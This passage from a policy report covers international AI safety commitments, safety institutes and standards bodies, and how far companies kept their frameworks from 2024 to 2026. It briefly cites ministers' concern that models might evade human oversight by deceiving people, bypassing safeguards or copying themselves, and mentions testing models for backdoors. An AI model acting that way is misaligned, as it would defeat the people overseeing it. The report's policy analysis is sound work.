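The same leaders attached a statement of intent on AI safety science. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating tests and data sets. The leaders intended to promote the development and adoption of international standards. They also aimed to build an international network for safety science, which they founded later that year.

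Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May. They included India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the ten countries behind the declaration. China took part in the discussions but signed neither text, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Zhipu was the only one of the first sixteen companies whose home government did not sign the ministerial statement.

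Ministers described two kinds of model capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help people outside governments make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities involved.

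The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement itself, ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They didn't name a body to write the proposals or say how governments would adopt them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* remarked that the statement lacked specifics.

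The plan mattered because it could have provided a check on the companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets it as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits the industry had set for itself.

### What became of the shared thresholds

In the most substantial follow-up, Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford University, asked experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that authorities should be able to enforce them. Most also wanted companies to disclose any breach publicly, which the Seoul commitments do not explicitly require.

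But the experts did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or how many levels there should be. They also warned that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey is weaker evidence on whether governments should use thresholds at all, because the researchers did not ask that directly and acknowledged that their questions might have suggested that thresholds were desirable.

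Governments had become more tentative about thresholds by the time of the Paris summit. In May 2024 ministers had planned to identify them, but *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the announcement of an expert panel on 7 February 2025, described an international conversation about "whether" they could be useful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an OECD blog post, summarises what experts from AI companies, the nuclear industry and aviation said when the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought them together in Paris.

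Aviation has a precise limit on risk. The American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could yet set such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems change quickly and have many uses, and there is little data on past accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its experts began to discuss thresholds. The meeting ended with a list of open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

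France had also changed the summit's emphasis. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that states had agreed in Seoul to define risk thresholds as a next step, but that the French hosts were emphasising access to AI and sharing its benefits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that this focus disappointed some civil-society groups.

The shared thresholds did not appear later either. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set, and described the thresholds governments had proposed as vague or high-level. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still identified a need for actionable criteria and cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. The companies' own thresholds therefore remained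 the main ones in use, and there was no common AI threshold for companies to follow under the clause that told them to align with international agreements.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, as well as 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined the Seoul commitments two months later. The initiative came from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

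Singer found similar promises and some identical language in the two texts, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Elmgren, Singer and Guest also write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. The table compares the Seoul text with the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

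| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Red-teaming before release or update, with attention to uses in industry, education, health care, finance and law |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds that the company must explain and illustrate | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Reaching the limit | Effective safeguards, or no development or deployment | No specific response |
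| Disclosure | A published framework and reports on its use; more detail for governments | Safety measures, and the capabilities, limitations and risks of models |
| Data and infrastructure | Mainly the security of unreleased weights | Protection against poisoned training data, encryption, regular attack tests and an incident plan |
| Models that anyone may download | No separate provision | Appropriate safety measures |
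| International standards | Contribute to them and take them into account | No mention |

The similarity is strongest in the parts that Seoul took from the White House commitments, such as red-teaming, public information about models and research on risks. Most of what Seoul added is missing. A "baseline" could serve as a threshold, but the companies did not promise to explain how they chose it or to stop if a model failed to meet it. Singer suggests that firm limits may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

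However, the Chinese text may be more likely to become law. Singer points out that recommendations and an industry pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry's backing also gives the promises more weight than a purely private agreement would have.

A revised version appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The bilingual text on Secrss, a Chinese security news site, adds a promise to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk situations, and a seventh commitment on international cooperation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference, reports that five more companies had signed and that a new website described 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. The newsletter found these descriptions too generic to show what any one company was doing. CAICT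 said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

Accounts differ on how firmly the companies supported the revision. Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader disputes this in a comment under their article, arguing that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first version.

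The revision still set no thresholds. But that month the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. A companion report described tests of 18 models against these red lines and indicators. The laboratory was not a signatory, and the commitments do not require any company to use its framework.

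## Safety institutes and the dispute over which countries set standards, 2024 to early 2026

The ministers at Seoul wanted shared risk thresholds but named nobody to write them. The most likely candidates were the safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By August 2024, Japan, Singapore and Canada also had institutes, and the European Union's AI Office did similar work.

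Safety institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release and under voluntary agreements with the developers. They also study testing methods and advise their governments. The British and American institutes have no power to block a release.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, gave three reasons why the institutes could help prepare standards: they combine technical staff with government authority, they already work with one another across borders, and they can bring together companies, academics and civil-society groups in their own countries. They also don't need to sell documents, whereas ISO and IEC earn royalties from standards that are mostly paywalled. But in 2024 the institutes had done little work on standards. The American institute was explicitly tasked with such work, while most of the others, including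 the British one, would have needed a wider mandate and more staff.

### Three groupings of countries

Fort compared three groups of countries in which the institutes could work on standards and rated each on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise.

| | Seoul Declaration signatories | United States and China | Whole membership of SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | High | Medium | Low |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High |
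| Expertise | High | High | Low |
| Standards it suits | Management processes; testing, measurement and performance | Management processes | Terminology; interfaces between systems |
| Example | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them | Shared methods for interpreting models |
| Hand-over to ISO and IEC | Members submit the finished text to SC 42 | None specified | None needed |

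The first group is the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Declaration. A small group of allies could write standards quickly and revise them often, using their institutes' own research. Thresholds suit such a group because its members are more likely to agree on how much risk to accept. However, nearly all of them are rich, so China and others could reject the standards, and the established standards bodies might resent a competitor. Fort hoped that other countries would copy the standards anyway, much as companies outside Europe often follow EU rules so they can sell there.

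This group could lose much of the time it had saved once the work passes to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024. If all of them vote, a draft needs 26 votes in favour, so the ten Seoul countries would have to win over 16 others. (The European Union has no vote.) Ten votes against would defeat the draft at the enquiry stage, even if every other member supported it.

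The second group has the United States and China at its centre, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories as mediators. Both countries have many AI experts experienced in international standards work, and a common baseline could ease the pressure on each to cut corners to stay ahead. China had no formal safety institute in 2024, but Fort named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the think tank behind the Chinese companies' commitments, as possible counterparts. China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, so Fort also considered talks between the two countries alone.

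Such talks would probably be private and exclude industry, civil society and most governments. American officials also suspected China of using international bodies for its own ends. Fort therefore suggested starting with management processes such as incident response, which could build trust. Each side can adopt such processes without sharing its models or test results. The paper doesn't explain how an agreed text would reach ISO and IEC, though either country could propose it there, and a draft backed by both would face fewer opponents.

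In the third group, the institutes would work inside SC 42. An institute would have to advise its country's national body or persuade it to nominate an institute researcher as an expert. The advantage is wide acceptance, because Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia take part as well as the richer countries. The disadvantages are that procedures are slow and reviews usually come only every five years. National bodies also often lack deep knowledge of AI and depend on outside experts, many of them from industry. Fort thought that advice from the institutes could reduce industry's influence.

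Fort's example for this group is shared methods for working out what happens inside a model. It is less convincing, because the same paper cites a plan by the American standards agency NIST that listed such methods among the topics needing more basic research before anyone could standardise them.

Fort preferred SC 42 to two other international bodies. Critics said the ITU's weak procedures let through politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies had stopped taking part in its work. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes AI standards, draws a disproportionate share of its participants from the United States. The three groupings could operate side by side, with the institutes keeping their work consistent.

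### The founding of the Network

The institutes founded their own network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was close to Fort's first group, but Germany and Italy were not separate members, and Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul Declaration, had joined.

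Some researchers wanted the Network to prepare standards from the start. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members seek agreement on safety practices, particularly the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* urged members to explain how their group differed from existing international initiatives.

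The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) was more cautious. Its priorities were research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and most of the specific plans applied only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members hoped to support common principles and best practices, but they did not promise to write a standard or take up the thresholds that ministers had discussed six months earlier.

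The United States became the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), the members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. An outsider could check reproducibility by repeating a test and comparing the results, but the other qualities would need much more definition before anyone could check them.

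American, British and Singaporean experts had also led a first joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent things when it should rely on a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. That finding was probably more useful for standards than any score, because countries cannot apply the same limit to a model's abilities until they measure those abilities in the same way.

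### The Paris summit

The Network had planned further joint tests for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. By then Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, and the summit did not include the American institute, which still chaired the Network, as Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May.

The closing statement mainly covered wider access to AI, its effects on work, its energy use, and international cooperation. It called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But it set no risk thresholds and contained no plan for a standard on frontier risk.

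About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration. The United States and Britain, which had set up the first safety institutes, declined. The US government thought the safety debate had gone too far, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government did not share that view, but said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security.

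Companies made no new promises at Paris comparable to those of Seoul. Some joined a coalition on the environmental effects of AI.

### New names for the institutes and the Network

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Testing frontier models remained its main task.

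The American change went further. Axios reported in late May 2025 that officials were considering the name Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but in June the Commerce Department chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), omitting "safety" and putting "standards" first. The institute's industry consortium, which had grown to about 280 members, dropped "safety" from its name a year later, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's six new working groups still deals with risks and impacts, and another with chemical and biological security.

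In autumn 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains that the president had ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the new name could confuse readers of any standard the institute helps write.

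The Network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented the change as a response to the pace of AI development and announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. The new name describes a narrower subject on which members could still agree, because two governments can share a method for measuring a model's hacking ability even if they disagree about whether that ability should prevent the model's release.

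### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the principle that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. The count later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

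The United States and Britain supported India's declaration but had not supported France's. Security and trust make up only one of the Indian declaration's seven broad themes, which also include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The declaration also emphasises respect for national sovereignty. A government could endorse it without accepting any outside check on its own developers.

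Companies made two new promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, one is about measuring how people use AI in the real economy and the other is about testing AI systems across languages and cultures. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* adds that the usage data should inform policy on jobs and other issues.

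The second promise has some value for safety because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. A standard for multilingual tests could also build on this promise. But unlike the Seoul commitments, neither promise sets a limit on risk or requires a company to hold back a model.

### Who should write the rules

The U.S. government wants industry to develop standards voluntarily and American work to shape them. When the U.S. Department of Commerce created CAISI, it told the new centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats both aims using the new term. Because the United States has only one vote in SC 42, it would have to achieve this dominance by supplying drafts,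 experts and test methods that others accept. Announcing the aim gives other delegations a reason to look for a national advantage in American proposals, even technically sound ones.

China favours rules made in forums open to every country, with the United Nations at the centre. Its action plan of July 2025 also supported standards work through ISO, IEC and ITU, where Chinese delegations are already active. At home it was moving towards detailed requirements. Fort mentions a draft standard with specific tests that a generative AI model must pass before its developer can register it.

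The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese group, made a more technical case for cooperation. It called for coordinated testing that produces comparable evidence, and for coordinated verification that lets others check whether organisations keep their safety commitments. The report assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in testing, verification and accountability than in setting up institutions. Contributors included CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, and one of the two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. The report says it represents no country's position, so it is only indirect evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

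The European Union wants standards that support its laws, and asks the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. These bodies cooperate with ISO and IEC, and Europe can use an international standard where it fits European law. A standard written mainly to keep regulation light would probably not fit, so American and European aims may conflict even when their experts agree on how to run a test.

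Many other countries have neither a leading developer nor a market large enough to impose their own rules. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described the company commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance". But at the same summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains intended to counter Chinese AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain, Japan and South Korea already belonged. These governments want to help write the rules, but they also depend on American technology.

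### British testers and American models

That dependence became a problem for Britain in 2026. News reports that autumn said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI also said in a letter published in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

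The following month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, The Indian Express reported. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which shows that Britain had access to at least one new American model. He did not list all the others, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied theirs. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. Narayan said he was confident that Britain could test the newest models, but added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

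AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with developers, and those agreements give Britain little protection if the developers' own government objects. The same problem would affect an international standard that required tests by several countries' institutes, because a government's objection could prevent even a willing developer from complying.

### The three groupings in practice

The Network has come closest to the first grouping, but it has not yet worked as fast as Fort expected. It completed its first evaluation guidance in July 2026, about 20 months after its founding, which is no faster than some full ISO standards. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to test models, but it does not set safety thresholds, which were Fort's main example for that grouping. However, the Network survived a change of American government. AISI's *International evaluation best practice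 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024, and NIST published the Network's areas of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

Fort also assumed strong institutes when rating the group's expertise highly. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). It had no permanent director in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of a plan to move three senior officials there too. Some observers thought this could bring the centre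 more influence and money, while critics feared officials might alter or suppress its findings. Foreign governments would have reason to hesitate to base a standard on results they could not see.

The second grouping has made less progress. China is not in the Network, and CAISI's tasks include assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" and checking them for backdoors or foreign influence. In 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. Such a test could produce useful information about the model, but the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on the method before either could treat the result as evidence under a shared standard.

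SC 42 remains the only one of the three in which the United States, China, India and most European countries all have a formal vote. Its procedures were no faster than in 2024, and formal drafting of a standard on frontier risk began only in 2026. The institutes can contribute their test methods through their national standards bodies, as Fort proposed, but they have no vote.

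## Whether companies kept their commitments

Evidence on whether companies kept their 2023 and 2024 commitments comes from the companies' own reports and from researchers and campaigners who read what companies publish. It shows fairly well which documents exist but reveals much less about what happens inside the companies.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues answered their 30 yes-or-no questions about the sixteen signatories using only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and the rules of bounty schemes. Leaks and press reports did not count. A company earned a point only if the researchers found a document showing that it had done what the passage describes. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

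The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first did much better than the eight that followed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to keep their commitments, so the researchers suspect that the first group did better because the commitments suited its business better.

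| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed dangers |
| 2. Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with government |
| 3. Security of weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
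| 5. Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Includes companies that make neither |
| 6. Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority |
| 8. AI for major problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

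The security of model weights has the lowest average score of the commitments on either of the paper's figures, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The figures differ only because the paper lists Palantir among the zero scores in one place and gives it full marks in another.

The high score for marking content is misleading because half of the companies had no model that produces sound or images and received full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any promise. Many of them already followed an industry standard for documenting where images and recordings come from, so this promise also had the most developed technical standard behind it.

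A low score can mean that a company did little, or that it did a lot but published nothing. A developer that protects its weights very well but doesn't describe this publicly gets the same zero as one with no protection. Scores can also be too high, because a published description earns the point whether or not staff follow it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

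The companies' own claims were not a reliable guide to whether they had kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues rejected claims by Meta and Salesforce. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was public. Salesforce cited a bounty scheme as evidence, but the scheme did not say whether it covered AI systems.

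Their study also has no baseline. Some companies were red-teaming their models before July 2023, and every company has a commercial reason to advertise what its models can do. A score for 2024 therefore can't show how much a company changed because of its promise. The researchers recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done on each commitment, including anything they would not have done otherwise.

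### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

Ten months after the February 2025 deadline, only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories were on the list of safety frameworks kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks. Six had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That left eight companies without a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count and reports that the eight include all three Chinese signatories.

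In September 2026, nineteen months after the deadline, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks for *Silent Revision* and again counted twelve developers that had published one. The other 40 per cent of signatories had not kept the promise to publish a framework, which was the easiest to check.

Some of the twelve also left out part of what they had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine frameworks, conditions for stopping a deployment in nine, and conditions for stopping development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break it. Leaving out the conditions for stopping is harder to defend, because every signatory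 had promised to set them out.

### Ratings of the frameworks

The most detailed rating comes from the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores range from 0 per cent, for a topic the framework omits, to 100 per cent, for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

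Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's commitments the highest score, 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI's with 33. Cohere's came last with 8, and the median was 18. They acknowledge that industries with decades of experience are a demanding comparison. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing passage on every criterion. Much of the gap is therefore not due to missing science, because a competitor had already written a better commitment.

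The ranking has three limitations. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They rated the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so a company can score well with promises it does not keep.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a broader and more recent rating. A panel of outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The panel gave American school grades in six areas, using public data and information from the companies. One area was safety frameworks, which had four indicators. In that area, the best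 grade was a B minus and two companies failed.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. They still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies may not accept the institute's grades as neutral, because it is also an advocate. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" when the index appeared.

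The two organisations sometimes rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only commitments in each company's framework, and that Google DeepMind's framework contained more optional wording, whereas the institute also considers research and other conduct. A buyer or regulator who wanted one reliable grade would first have to decide whether to judge only a company's framework or its wider conduct as well.

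### Following a published framework

There is much less evidence that companies follow their frameworks, and it comes from a few individual cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audit exists.

One case counts in favour of the frameworks. As Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with dangerous weapons. Zhang and colleagues recount that the company activated its next level of safeguards as a precaution, which strengthened protection of the model's weights and made its restrictions harder to get round. The framework required the company to act on uncertain evidence, and it did so despite the added burden.

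xAI's conduct was different. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version appeared in August without those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed itself to sharing evaluation results. An outsider could notice the missing document because xAI had promised to publish something.

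Some frameworks leave so much to the company's judgement that they would be difficult to violate. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) separated what OpenAI's framework claims from what it requires, and concluded that the framework lets the chief executive override safety recommendations. If so, OpenAI could release a model against its safety staff's advice and still comply with its framework.

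### The OECD's reports on the Hiroshima code

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the Hiroshima code, as the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) explains. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is a questionnaire that follows the code's eleven actions. Organisations are supposed to complete it every year, describing in their own words how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes the answers on its website. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare companies' answers more easily than their safety frameworks, which each developer organises in its own way.

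The first reports came from technology and telecommunications companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and NTT, as well as advisory firms and research and educational institutions. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 submissions in a paper for the OECD, although the OECD's page now lists 25 for the first round. In a summary reproduced in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. It also said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools.

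These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD does not certify them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD says a listing on its website is neither an endorsement nor a certification. Participation is voluntary, and organisations with good practices have more reason to respond, so the findings cannot be taken as typical of the industry.

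The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It is shorter and easier for small firms to complete, and it now covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. More than 50 companies had pledged to take part, according to the OECD (2026). The next analysis will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026. The revision may produce many more reports, but it does not add an outside check on them. For a standard on frontier risk, the most useful part is probably the shared set of questions, because an auditor could later demand evidence for the answers.

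### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers, passage by passage. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and including these in the total lowers the share to just under half.

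The companies' explanations of their revisions were often incomplete. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, a reader could not fully identify 64 per cent of the changes from it. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a general hint about the type of change counts as identifying it. Weakened commitments went unmentioned more often than strengthened ones (70 against 52 per cent). Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for speeding up AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

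Zhu's figures call for some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only person who checked the results. The model came from Anthropic, whose policies were part of the study. Coding by other models gave broadly similar results for the direction of the changes, but less similar results for whether a company had announced them.

The most important revision in the study was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

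Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, it would fall behind, and the world would not necessarily be safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It also introduces a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for external review.

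Anthropic's new policy is arguably more honest than its old one. A promise that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures the public, while a risk report with an outside reviewer gives people something to examine even if the company never pauses. But a report only describes a danger, and the old policy also said what Anthropic would do about it.

Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The director warned that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually with no single moment that forces a decision. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company with dangerous competitors. The change would become a breach only if Anthropic went ahead with a model whose remaining risk exceeded its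 own threshold.

Zhu also criticizes how Anthropic presented the revision. The company published marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but not for this one, the largest. Of the revision's 86 significant changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and 4 strengthened one. In the accompanying explanation, Anthropic discussed at length why it had loosened its promises, but readers could not fully identify 58 of the changes from it. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 in November 2026.

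### Why competition weakens a promise

Suppose five developers' models each contribute a fifth of the total risk. If one developer pauses alone, it removes at most a fifth of the risk, and less if its customers move to the other four. But it alone loses sales, investment and staff. If all five pause together, they remove the entire risk and none loses customers to the others. Each developer may therefore prefer a joint pause to a race and still be unwilling to pause alone.

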